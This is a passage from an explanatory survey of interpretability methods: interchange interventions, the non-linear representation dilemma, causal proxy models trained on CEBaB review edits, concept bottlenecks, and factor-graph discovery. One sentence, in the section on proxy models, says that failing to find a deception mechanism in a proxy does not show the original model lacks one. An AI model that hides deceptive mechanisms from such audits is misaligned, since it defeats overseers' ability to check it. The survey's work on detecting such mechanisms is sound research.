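Perfect scores are rare outside small tasks. If 70% of swaps work, we can't tell from that number alone whether the algorithm is mostly right or a completely misleading explanation of the network. Pîslar and colleagues raise this problem and address it by letting the algorithm vary with the input. For example, a combined model might compute x + y first when x is small, compute y + z first when x is medium-sized, and leave the intermediate steps unspecified when x is large.

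A combined model is scored on faithfulness, measured by its IIA, and on strength, the share of inputs for which it specifies an intermediate step. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but no strength. To balance the two, the method computes the result of swapping every pair of inputs under every candidate model. A greedy search then assigns each model the largest set of inputs on which it reaches a chosen level of faithfulness.

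On the addition task, combined models covered more inputs than single models when the required IIA was 90% or more, but not when it was 80%. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At 100% IIA, single models covered at most half the inputs, while one combined model covered 75% and another covered 88%.

The search requires the 100%, so the finding is how much of the input space it can cover. It also chooses the groups using the same swaps it then counts, and it counts only swaps within a group. With 64 inputs, some of the gain could come from this freedom to choose the groups. The search also doesn't show what the inputs in a group have in common.

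Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address that last problem in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The first example is a GPT-2 small that evaluates "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is the result of comparing two tokens. The initial hypothesis has the final answer as its only variable. At one site in layer 7, swaps of the final answer have an IIA of about 78%. The largest group of inputs consists mainly of those where "o₁ and o₂" is false, so the final answer equals o₃. The site therefore stores o₃, which can be mistaken for the final answer whenever the two are equal. Making "o₁ and o₂" a separate variable and repeating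 the procedure leads to an earlier site that stores o₁. The network could have computed the equivalent formula "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", but the swap results fit the first formula better.

They also test Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, on questions about a list of ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs are interchangeable at the site they examine. The large group consists mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, so the hypothesis works at the ends of the list and fails in the middle. A classifier that uses only the position selects inputs with an IIA of 90%, while one that uses the model's internal features reaches 98%, so position does not fully determine where the hypothesis works.

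High accuracy within a group can also be uninformative. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues look for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that stores the language spoken in a city. The IIA on held-out cities is only 14.3%, but sorting the cities produces an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group with IIAs of about 98%. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so any intervention that leaves the output unchanged would pass. Swaps between cities with different languages are more informative, and most of them fail. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace preserves a few coarse language clusters and does not represent language in general.

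Sorting inputs still has to start from a task and a candidate algorithm, and Li and colleagues describe their method as a structured program search. They note that most of their hypotheses have a single variable and that errors could accumulate in larger hypotheses.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS uses a rotation, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. A network could store a variable in some curved, non-linear way, and a more flexible alignment map might find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The theorem concerns interchange interventions, and the map at each layer can be any reversible function of that layer's activations. It makes five assumptions:

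- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm one unit and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The paper shows that the second assumption almost always holds for a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, though in practice these models seem able to produce every output.

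The addition task shows how the argument works. Each input has its own activations, so a map can convert those for (1, 2, 3) into two coordinates, one containing x + y = 3 and the other a code for the whole input. Replacing the 3 with the 9 from the source (4, 5, 7) pairs a 9 with the code for (1, 2, 3), a combination that no real input produces. The map can therefore convert this pair back into any activations, including some that make the network output 12. With 19 possible values of x + y and 1,000 inputs, there are 19,000 combinations, of which only 1,000 occur naturally. The map can assign suitable activations to each of the other 18,000. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

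In this construction, the map itself adds x and y. The network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce every output, so it would also pass if the hypothesis were y + z.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find it. The paper therefore tries to learn one, using a reversible neural network in place of the rotation in DAS. In a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality, rotations found the two equality checks in the early layers but did much worse in the third. With the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map used. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

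The language-model experiments used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the Pythia language models tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn this task. The flexible map nevertheless reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size.

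These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, but they can't extend to every possible trial. If the source and the base are the same input, the swap changes nothing under any map, so a network that gets that input wrong fails the trial. Such pairs are presumably rare in a random sample, but a researcher could easily add them.

One algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first object and computes everything else at the end, clearly failed, staying near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggest that the map was too small for this algorithm, since the activations do seem to contain the information.

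### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

Defenders of causal abstraction can accept the theorem and conclude that the choice of map is part of the hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* takes this approach, defining a system as implementing an algorithm only relative to a permitted class of translations. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry decades ago, arguing that almost any physical system runs almost any program if "running a program" is defined loosely enough.

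The usual restriction is to linear maps such as rotations. One argument for this is that later layers can easily read out information stored linearly. Researchers have also found linear representations of variables in many tasks, including arithmetic, factual recall and games. As of 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known demonstration of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. However, some small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence use an activation vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position, so no rotation can separate the two variables.

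Linear maps seem to track what a network has learned. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did and approached 100% only at the end. Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy is therefore a useful control. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no formal reason to prefer the linear result. It also notes that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the task themselves.

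The other reply is that a map built to fit particular inputs should fail on new ones, but this depends on how different the new inputs are. The 100% scores on untrained models came from held-out prompts, so an ordinary train-test split did not expose the problem. When the test prompts used names that never appeared in training, the flexible map's IIA was low. A split like this is a much stronger test, but it requires deciding which differences between inputs the algorithm should ignore. Benchmarks such as MIB, which compare methods for locating variables on shared tasks, require similar choices.

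Even a linear map can produce a false match. *Parasite Features* begins with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" from the number of the subject. It then adds a unit that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but has no outgoing connections and so can't affect anything. To test the absurd hypothesis that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, it chooses a direction halfway between the new unit and the direction that controls the verb's number.

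Suppose we swap the value along this direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The sentences differ by 2 in the gender unit, but the swap moves the activations by 1 along the gender unit and by 1 along the number direction. The first movement has no effect, while the second can change "is" to "are". The swap therefore seems to show that gender controls the verb, even though the network doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

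Even without units added for the purpose, real networks often have some directions that happen to separate inputs by a property and others that steer the output. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS joined such unrelated directions in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be faithful.

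In the constructed example, a further intervention, fixing the gender unit at 0, would reveal the error. It leaves every ordinary output unchanged, which could not happen if the network used gender to choose the verb. This check is harder in a real network, where a direction that separates inputs by gender may also carry information that the network uses for something else.

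## Proxy models trained on labelled counterfactuals

Nobody has a short algorithm for judging a restaurant review, so researchers have no proposed algorithm to test against the network. A proxy model instead predicts how changing a named concept would affect the network's output. For example, it might predict how the network's rating would change if the reviewer had disliked the food and everything else had stayed the same. Researchers can check these predictions by rewriting the review and running the original network on the new version.

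### Measuring the effect of one concept

Wu and colleagues took their restaurant reviews from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that began with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited the reviews, each time making the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or unmentioned, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for these four concepts, and five gave it a star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the change the editor intended.

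Let N(x) be the list of probabilities that the network gives to ratings of one to five stars. The effect of changing a concept in one review is then

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

An explanation method has to estimate this effect from the original review and a description of the change, without the edited text. The method's error is the average distance between the estimated and measured effects.

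One of the paper's toy reviews is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", and one of its edits makes the lobster terrible. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on the original review | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Network on the edited review | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Measured effect | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
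| Proxy's prediction for the edited review | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Estimated effect | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The two effects differ by 0.2 in one column and 0.1 in two others, so the straight-line (L2) distance between them is √0.06, or about 0.24. The network's average rating falls from 3.8 to 2.5 stars, while the proxy predicts a fall to 2.9. Abraham and colleagues also report the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the effects (0.09 here), and the difference in their lengths (0.15). A method that always predicted no change would have an L2 error of 0.55, the length of the measured effect, on this review. An L2 error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the effects are.

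These effects describe the network, not restaurants. When service went from bad to good, human raters gave 0.98 more stars on average, but a BERT model fine-tuned on the reviews gave 1.42 more. For food, the figures were 1.84 and 1.90. A method that reproduced the raters' response to service would therefore underestimate BERT's.

Most explanation methods did badly on the benchmark. Abraham and colleagues found that nearly all the established methods did no better than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the concept labels that the edited review should have and takes the difference between the network's outputs for that review and the original. None of the established methods had used the edited reviews for training.

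### Two ways to signal the change

Wu and colleagues did train on such pairs. Their Causal Proxy Model P has an imitation loss, which makes it match the original network N on ordinary reviews, and a counterfactual loss, which makes it match N's output on the edited review x′ when P itself receives only the original x:

- imitation loss = CE(N(x), P(x))
- counterfactual loss = CE(N(x′), P(x, told to change the concept))

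CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. N's weights stay fixed throughout.

The two variants differ in how they signal the change to the proxy. The input variant appends a special token to the review, with a separate token for each change, such as "food becomes negative". The hidden-state variant uses interchange intervention training, with the swaps made inside the proxy. For BERT, the researchers reserved a slice of 192 numbers in layer 10 for each concept. To make the food negative, they replace the food slice with its value on another review that criticises the food. The proxy gets no other information about the change, so training pushes it to store whatever matters about food in that slice.

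In one example, "loud" affected the rating most through the noise slice, and "friendly" and "waiter" did so through the service slice. But "delicious" also affected the rating through the service slice, so the slices did not separate the concepts perfectly.

The best earlier method had an L2 error of 0.74 on BERT. With 19,684 training pairs from human edits, the input and hidden-state variants of the proxy both reduced this to 0.45. With matched real reviews in place of edits, the input variant reached 0.63. Another approach used GPT-3 to write the edited review and ran the original network on the result. Its error was usually slightly higher than the best proxy's, but on an LSTM, an older type of network, it had an error of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the hidden-state variant. These results date from 2022 and cover small models and short texts.

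Query access is enough to compute these losses, but every proxy in the experiments started with a copy of the original model's weights, which an outside auditor wouldn't have.

Wu and colleagues also suggest deploying the proxy in place of the original. The hidden-state proxies did the task about as well as the original models, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy across the five ratings) of 0.69 against BERT's 0.70 and 0.68 against GPT-2's 0.65. They also predicted their own responses to edits more accurately than they predicted the original's, with an error of 0.36 rather than 0.41 for GPT-2. Deploying the proxy is reasonable for someone still choosing a model, though an error of 0.36 is still substantial. It doesn't help explain decisions the original has already made.

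### A causal graph over the concepts

Concepts can also affect each other. In a medical example from Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, smoking influences both cholesterol and weight, which in turn bear on a prediction of cardiac arrest. Their proxy is a structural causal model whose variables are the labelled concepts and the original network's score. In its simpler version, each concept's probability is

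concept k = σ(bₖ + logit(uₖ) + Σ wⱼₖ · logit(concept j))

The sum runs over the concepts j with an arrow into k. The function σ turns any number into a probability, logit does the reverse, and uₖ is the part of the concept that comes directly from the input. A similar formula estimates the network's score. Training makes the concept values match their labels and the estimated score match the network's, and it keeps the u's independent of each other. To estimate an effect, the researchers force a concept to a high or low value and recompute the score.

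The method takes the graph as an input. Experts can draw it, or a causal discovery algorithm can infer it from the concept labels and the network's scores. Moreira and colleagues tried three such algorithms, along with a trivial graph in which every concept points directly to the score. An inferred graph depends on the same sort of assumptions as any graph learned from observations. Arrows between concepts describe how the concepts are related in the data, not steps inside the network.

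In recognising warblers in bird photographs, the simpler version had a fidelity of 94.3%, defined as one minus the average error in the score. An ordinary network trained to imitate the same scores, with no concepts, reached 96.3%. A second version, whose weights vary from one input to the next, reached 98.8%, but it computes those weights partly from the original network's score, so it receives the number it is supposed to predict. High fidelity is also easy to reach on this task because only about 13% of the birds are warblers. If the network's scores average about 0.13, a proxy that always output 0 would have a fidelity of about 87%.

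DiConStruct trains on labelled examples without counterfactual pairs. Moreira and colleagues evaluate fidelity and concept accuracy, but neither metric measures whether the predicted effects are correct. They also assume that the named concepts are enough to account for the network's behaviour, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

### When a concept score doesn't mean what its name says

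Labels are expensive, and a popular way to avoid most of the work is the post-hoc concept bottleneck. It keeps a trained network's early layers, adds a small layer that converts their activations into concept scores, and trains a new classifier that uses only those scores. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the concept layer π faithful if it minimises

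E[ Loss(π(f(x)), c) ]

where f(x) is the activations, c is the true concept labels, and the average is over inputs from the task itself. This is a narrower sense of "faithful" than in most of this field. It requires the "striped" score to track stripes, whether or not the original network used stripes to make its decisions.

Good accuracy on the task doesn't show that the condition holds. If the activations vary in only m directions, m random measurements are enough to recover them, just as m independent equations determine m unknowns, and the new classifier can then do whatever the original did. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random concepts.

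Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two ways for the condition to fail, and test both on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. The first is training the concept layer on a different kind of image. A concept layer trained on abstract patterns recognised concepts with 98% accuracy on those patterns but 77% on the shapes. The bottleneck still classified the shapes perfectly, but accuracy fell to 21% when the researchers replaced its final classifier with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. The learned classifier had therefore been compensating for bad concept scores.

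The second is taking labels from a vision-language model that makes systematic mistakes. At the point where training on these labels ends, the gradient of the true loss is proportional to

E[ (supplied label − true label) ⊗ f(x) ]

The symbol ⊗ means that every label error is multiplied by every activation. The result is zero if the labels are right or if the errors are unrelated to the activations. Flipping 25% of the correct labels at random still gave 98% concept accuracy, while labels from the vision-language model CLIP gave 56%. Errors don't average out when they are related to the activations, for example when a labeller reports a boat whenever it detects water.

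Training a classifier to distinguish the two sets of images is a way to check for the first problem without concept labels for the task. The more accurate the classifier, the worse the concept layer is likely to transfer. Checking whether label errors are systematic, however, requires at least some true labels.

### Taking the concepts from the network

Choosing the concepts is a separate difficulty, since a list written beforehand may omit concepts the network uses. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) get the list from the network in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. They train a sparse autoencoder, which is related to a transcoder but reconstructs the same activations it reads, and treat each of its features as a candidate concept. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, compares ten images that activate a feature with ten that don't, then names the feature.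 It also labels up to about 1,000 images for each concept, and the researchers use those labels to train a concept bottleneck.

They call the result a Mechanistic CBM. When about five concepts accounted for 95% of the score for each class, its accuracy on a dataset of 200 bird species was 73.7%, compared with 76.7% for the original network and 69.1% for the best earlier bottleneck. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 76.2% for the original network. At the reported prices, naming and labelling the 2,648 ImageNet concepts would cost roughly $420.

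De Santis and colleagues ask whether such bottlenecks can serve as interpretable approximations of the original network. But they take only the concepts from the original and train a new final classifier to predict the correct answers rather than the original's outputs. They also compare the two models' accuracy rather than how often they agree. They found that replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy when about ten or more contributed to a decision. With three to five, the real concepts did better, which is some evidence that their content matters. They add that nobody has a systematic way to tell whether such a model has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation.

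### Explanations in sentences

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, train a proxy that writes explanations for a frozen classifier of images with text, such as memes that may be offensive. GPT-2 receives the classifier's internal representation of the input and learns from examples to write explanations. People wrote the examples for two of the three datasets. GPT-4o wrote those for the third, the memes, and the researchers checked them by hand. A further layer converts GPT-2's word scores back into a representation, and a copy of the original model's final classifier turns this into a prediction. The proxy learns to match the original's predictions on ordinary inputs and after interchange interventions that swap a random 20% of the units in both classifiers.

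The paper proves that if the two final classifiers are identical by the paper's definition, the whole proxy is a causal abstraction of the original. The proof relies on a lemma that, under this training, the path through GPT-2 returns the original representation unchanged. But if it does, the copied classifier will behave like the original whatever sentence GPT-2 writes. The copied classifier also receives scores for every possible word, not just the words GPT-2 writes, so information can pass through without appearing in the explanation. The theorem is therefore much better evidence that the proxy's predictions match the original's than that its sentences explain them.

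To test the method, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues altered the original model's internal representation enough to change its answer, then checked whether the proxy's answer changed with it. Their main score also accounts for how often the proxy still gave a valid answer. The full method scored highest in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, by margins ranging from less than half a point to more than 30 points.

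In one case, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed a storm, and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this reveals a shortcut. One could easily test this by adding colour to the picture and seeing whether the answer changes. Without that test, the explanation is a plausible hypothesis about the classifier.

### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

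CEBaB's edits are approximations, since a crowdworker has to imagine the review someone would have written after a worse meal. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *LIBERTy* by generating the texts from a causal model they wrote. The causal model sets the values of at least eight concepts, such as an applicant's gender, education and work experience, and GPT-4o turns them into a personal statement with a given persona and template. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, update the others that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. Their three datasets cover job applications, descriptions of medical symptoms, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence.

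They also introduced order-faithfulness, which measures how often a method correctly ranks two concept changes by the size of their effect on each output. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best method they compared scored 0.74. It searches for a real text that has the changed concept and is as similar as possible to the original, with similarity measured by a network fine-tuned on the task. A method that uses a language model to edit the original text scored 0.49.

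On CEBaB, by contrast, *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) had found edits by language models more accurate than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit short reviews, which is what CEBaB tests. The best method therefore depends partly on how the benchmark defines a correct counterfactual. The comparison didn't include Causal Proxy Models, so it doesn't show whether their advantage extends beyond restaurant reviews.

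### The same effects by another route

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which one model can stand in for another: it can make similar predictions, respond similarly when parts of the input are removed, or share internal mechanisms. Models can agree on the first and differ on the second. Counterfactual training addresses the second for labelled concepts, but a proxy can pass every such test and still work differently inside. In this example, food and service are each 0 for bad or 1 for good:

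```
Network:  count := food + service,    output := (count ≥ 1)
Proxy:    f := food,  s := service,   output := (f or s)
```

Every possible edit to the food or service has the same effect on the proxy's output as on the network's. In one review the food is bad and the service is good, and in a second review both are bad. Copying the proxy's food variable, f, from the second review into the first leaves the proxy's output at 1. The network has no separate food variable, only the count, and copying that from the second review changes its output to 0. The hidden-state variant of a Causal Proxy Model would still create a food slice for this network, because its training requires one. Starting the proxy from the original network's weights may make the two more likely to share mechanisms, but the CEBaB scores compare only their outputs.

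The same gap affects searches for dangerous mechanisms. Barez and colleagues point out that failing to find a mechanism for deception in a proxy doesn't show that the original model lacks one.

Unlabelled concepts can also distort the results for labelled ones. Suppose a network takes off half a star when a review complains about prices, which nobody has labelled. If 40% of reviews with bad food complain about prices, compared with 10% of those with good food, then matching real reviews on the four labelled concepts will exaggerate the effect of bad food by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 stars. Human edits avoid this as long as the editor leaves comments about prices unchanged. Neither matched reviews nor human edits would show that the network responds to prices.

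### Auditing named concepts

This may not matter for some purposes. A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring system treats applicants differently by race has already named the concept and is asking only about the system's outputs. If the system's decisions change when only the applicant's race changes, it matters little which internal variable carries the information. A sceptic can also repeat the audit with new edits to the applications.

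Toker and colleagues did something similar by adding up the changes in a model's output probabilities after each intervention. On job applications, GPT-4o responded less to gender and age than the other four models they tested, which they attribute to training intended to reduce bias. But when predicting violence against nurses, it responded more to race than the other four did, even though its developers had presumably considered race. Its response was 0.72, compared with 0.48 in the causal model that generated the data.

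The auditor still has to decide what else may change along with the concept. In CEBaB, an edit changes only the food. In the job applications, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, so a model could respond to the intervention without using gender itself. An auditor investigating direct discrimination needs edits that hold education and experience fixed, while one investigating overall disadvantage needs edits that let them change with gender.

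An auditor with good edited texts can get the effects directly by running the original network on them, so they don't need a proxy. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this by changing or removing concepts in questions to a language model, estimating how each concept affects the answers, and comparing the results with the concepts cited as reasons in the model's explanations. A proxy becomes useful when there are many more inputs than anyone can edit. Its errors on a held-out sample of edits indicate how far to trust it on the unedited inputs.

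## Proofs that a high-level causal model can be discovered without a hypothesis

Saulus and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, only one high-level causal model fits the network, if models that differ only in the names and scales of their variables count as the same. They don't need a proposed algorithm or labelled concepts, but it isn't clear that trained networks satisfy the assumptions.

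### Neurons that interact through a few factors

The proofs concern factor graphs. *Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs* (Lopez, Hütter and colleagues, 2022) introduced these to search for causal relations among thousands of variables, such as the activity of genes in single cells. In a factor graph of a neural network, earlier neurons determine the value of a hidden factor and influence later neurons only through that value. If 100 neurons influence 100 others through one factor, the graph needs 200 arrows instead of 10,000.

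Here is a small example with seven neurons and three factors:

- Z₁ has parents X₁ and X₂, and children X₄ and X₅.
- Z₂ has parents X₂ and X₃, and children X₅ and X₆.
- Z₃ has parents X₄ and X₆, and child X₇.

Nobody can record the factors. At best, a researcher can learn which neurons influence which others and write this as an adjacency matrix A, with a 1 where the row's neuron influences the column's. The table omits the columns for X₁, X₂ and X₃ because they contain only zeros.

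| | X₄ | X₅ | X₆ | X₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₇ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find the factors, we have to split A into two smaller matrices. Q records which neurons feed which factors, and R records which neurons each factor feeds:

A = Q ◇ Rᵀ, meaning A_ij = 1 if Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1 for at least one factor k

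This is a Boolean product, so an entry is 1 if at least one path exists. X₂ reaches X₅ through both Z₁ and Z₂, but the entry for X₂ and X₅ is still 1. The Boolean rank of A is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it, which is three here.

### Recovering the factors from the matrix

Saulus and colleagues' main assumption is that every factor has anchors. An in-anchor is a neuron that feeds only that factor, and an out-anchor is a neuron that depends only on that factor. Nobody needs to know beforehand which neurons are anchors.

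An in-anchor's row is the same as its factor's list of children. A neuron that feeds several factors has a longer row that combines their lists. The in-anchors are therefore the neurons with minimal rows, meaning non-empty rows that don't contain a smaller non-empty row. In the example, X₁ has the row {X₄, X₅}, X₃ has {X₅, X₆}, and X₄ and X₆ both have {X₇}, all of which are minimal. The row of X₂ is {X₄, X₅, X₆}, which contains the row of X₁, so X₂ is not an in-anchor.

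The columns give the parents in the same way. The minimal columns are {X₁, X₂} for X₄, {X₂, X₃} for X₆ and {X₄, X₆} for X₇. The column of X₅, {X₁, X₂, X₃}, is not minimal because it contains the columns of X₄ and X₆.

A minimal row and a minimal column belong to the same factor if there is a 1 where they cross. The row of X₁ has a 1 in the column of X₄ and a 0 in those of X₆ and X₇, so one factor has parents {X₁, X₂} and children {X₄, X₅}. Doing this for every row recovers the whole graph:

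| Factor | In-anchors | Out-anchor | Parents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | X₁ | X₄ | X₁, X₂ | X₄, X₅ |
| Z₂ | X₃ | X₆ | X₂, X₃ | X₅, X₆ |
| Z₃ | X₄, X₆ | X₇ | X₄, X₆ | X₇ |

One factor influences another if some neuron is a child of the first and a parent of the second. X₄ connects Z₁ to Z₃, and X₆ connects Z₂ to Z₃, but no neuron connects Z₁ and Z₂. The high-level graph is therefore Z₁ → Z₃ ← Z₂.

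Without anchors, the same matrix can have several factorisations. Suppose six earlier neurons form three pairs, and each pair influences a different two of three later neurons. We could explain these influences with one factor for each pair or one factor for each later neuron. Both graphs have three factors and reproduce the matrix exactly. The first has no out-anchors because every later neuron depends on two factors, and the second has no in-anchors because every earlier neuron feeds two factors. Saulus and colleagues use a smaller version of this matrix to show that some matrices have no factorisation with anchors.

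### Four theorems

The first theorem is that the factors form a causal abstraction of the neurons. Let L be the model over the neurons and H the model over the factors. The state map τ computes each factor from the activations of its parents, and the intervention map ω translates a change to a neuron into a change to the factors it feeds. Then for every input u and every intervention i that forces neurons to fixed values,

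τ(Solve(L with i; u)) = Solve(H with ω(i); u)

For example, let Z₁ = X₁ + X₂, Z₂ = X₂ + X₃, X₄ = 2Z₁, X₆ = Z₂ and Z₃ = X₄ + X₆. In the high-level model, Z₃ = 2Z₁ + Z₂. If X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 1, 2 and 3, then Z₁ is 3, Z₂ is 5 and Z₃ is 11. If a researcher then forces X₄ to 0, Z₃ becomes 0 + 5 = 5 in the network. In the high-level model, ω replaces the rule for Z₃ with Z₃ = 0 + Z₂, which also gives 5. The intervention leaves Z₁ at 3 but stops it from affecting Z₃.

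This theorem takes the factor graph as given, and its proof mostly consists of substituting one set of equations into another. The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs and permits overlaps, such as X₂ feeding both Z₁ and Z₂, which constructive abstraction rules out.

The second theorem is that the factorisation is unique. If A = Q ◇ Rᵀ and every factor has an in-anchor and an out-anchor, any other factorisation with the same properties is Q and R with the factors in a different order. The worked example above follows the proof. The theorem assumes that A is known. Saulus and colleagues obtain it using a result from Lopez and colleagues. If every factor has at least two parents, statistical independence in the data is enough to determine the direction of every arrow. For example, X₁ and X₂ become correlated among inputs with the same X₄. FCI also uses this pattern to direct arrows.

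Knowing the graph doesn't determine the factors' values. We could replace Z₁ with its cube and have X₄ and X₅ take the cube root, and every neuron would behave as before under every intervention. The third theorem limits this freedom when each factor is a linear function of its parents. If two models have the same factor graph and give the same behaviour for every neuron, then their versions of a factor are related by

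Z′ = αZ + β, with α ≠ 0

The proof depends on the out-anchor. Suppose the two versions of Z₁ gave different relative weights to X₁ and X₂. Then we could change X₁ and X₂ so that one version stayed fixed while the other took any value. X₄ depends only on Z₁ and behaves identically in both models, so it would have to stay fixed, and Z₁ would have no effect on it. That contradicts X₄ being a child of Z₁. A similar theorem holds if the neurons are linear functions of the factors.

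The fourth theorem covers models that fit imperfectly. Let Δ be the average squared distance between the two sides of the first theorem's equation when H is a learned model. Let S be the training objective, which is higher when the model predicts the neurons better. Then

Δ ≤ c(−S − C₀)

where C₀ depends only on the noise levels in the model and c also depends on how steeply the learned functions respond to their inputs. Better training therefore lowers the ceiling on the error. But c contains a sum with one term for each step in the longest chain of factors. If each step could multiply errors by 10, a chain of four factors would contribute a multiplier of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111. The bound also concerns an average over the training interventions, so rare interventions could still have large errors. And since it doesn't require anchors, a model with a small Δ could still have the wrong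 factors.

The complete list of assumptions is long:

| Assumption | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| Neurons influence each other only through factors, without loops | All four theorems |
| Each factor is an exact function of its parents, with no noise of its own | All four theorems |
| The recordings leave out no common cause | Learning A |
| Given its parents, a neuron is independent of everything it doesn't influence (the Markov property) | Learning A |
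| Every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow (faithfulness) | Learning A |
| Every factor has at least two parents | Learning A |
| Every factor has an in-anchor and an out-anchor | Unique factorisation; the factor values need only out-anchors |
| Factors are linear in their parents, or neurons are linear in the factors | Factor values |
| Activations can be any real number | Factor values |
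| The learned functions have limited steepness, and noise in the neurons is Gaussian | Error bound |
| The researcher knows the number of factors | Unique factorisation and training |
| The data include runs with interventions on neurons | Most of the experiments |

### Learning the factors from activations

The training method extends an algorithm by Lopez and colleagues. For every pair of a neuron and a factor, it learns whether the neuron is a parent of the factor, a child of it, or unconnected. It also learns functions that compute the factors from their parents and the neurons from their factors. Training adjusts the labels and functions together to predict the activation of every neuron except those the researchers have clamped to a chosen value.

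The search has three constraints. The graph can't contain loops, so in a layered network a factor's parents must all come from earlier layers than its children. Every factor must have both kinds of anchor. At most about 20% of the pairs can be connected.

Saulus and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. They generated only graphs with anchors, so these experiments test the search but don't show whether real systems have anchors. They matched each learned factor to a true one and averaged the correlations. The average was 0.83 when at least one of the two kinds of function was linear, a case in which the theory allows a perfect score of 1. When they mixed the true factors together with a random rotation, the scores were still between 0.64 and 0.70, so 0.83 is a smaller improvement than it would be over a baseline of zero.

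When both kinds of function were nonlinear, the average correlation fell to about 0.63. The theory predicts a fall, because the factors can then be recovered only up to an arbitrary invertible function. A measure that allows for nonlinear relationships gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64, though other measures that should also do so gave lower values.

In one of the easiest settings, with 16 variables and only linear functions, linear combinations of the learned factors reproduced the true factors perfectly, but the individual learned factors had an average correlation of only 0.88 with the true ones. The method had found all the relevant information without fully separating it into the true factors, even though only one separation is correct under the theorems. The cause is presumably the optimisation, and Saulus and colleagues report that results varied considerably between graphs.

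Interventions made little difference in a linear setting with 64 variables, where the score was 0.83 with only ordinary observations and 0.81 when the data included interventions. This is encouraging for systems that nobody can intervene on, though Saulus and colleagues caution that this setting may be simple.

### Divisibility by 6

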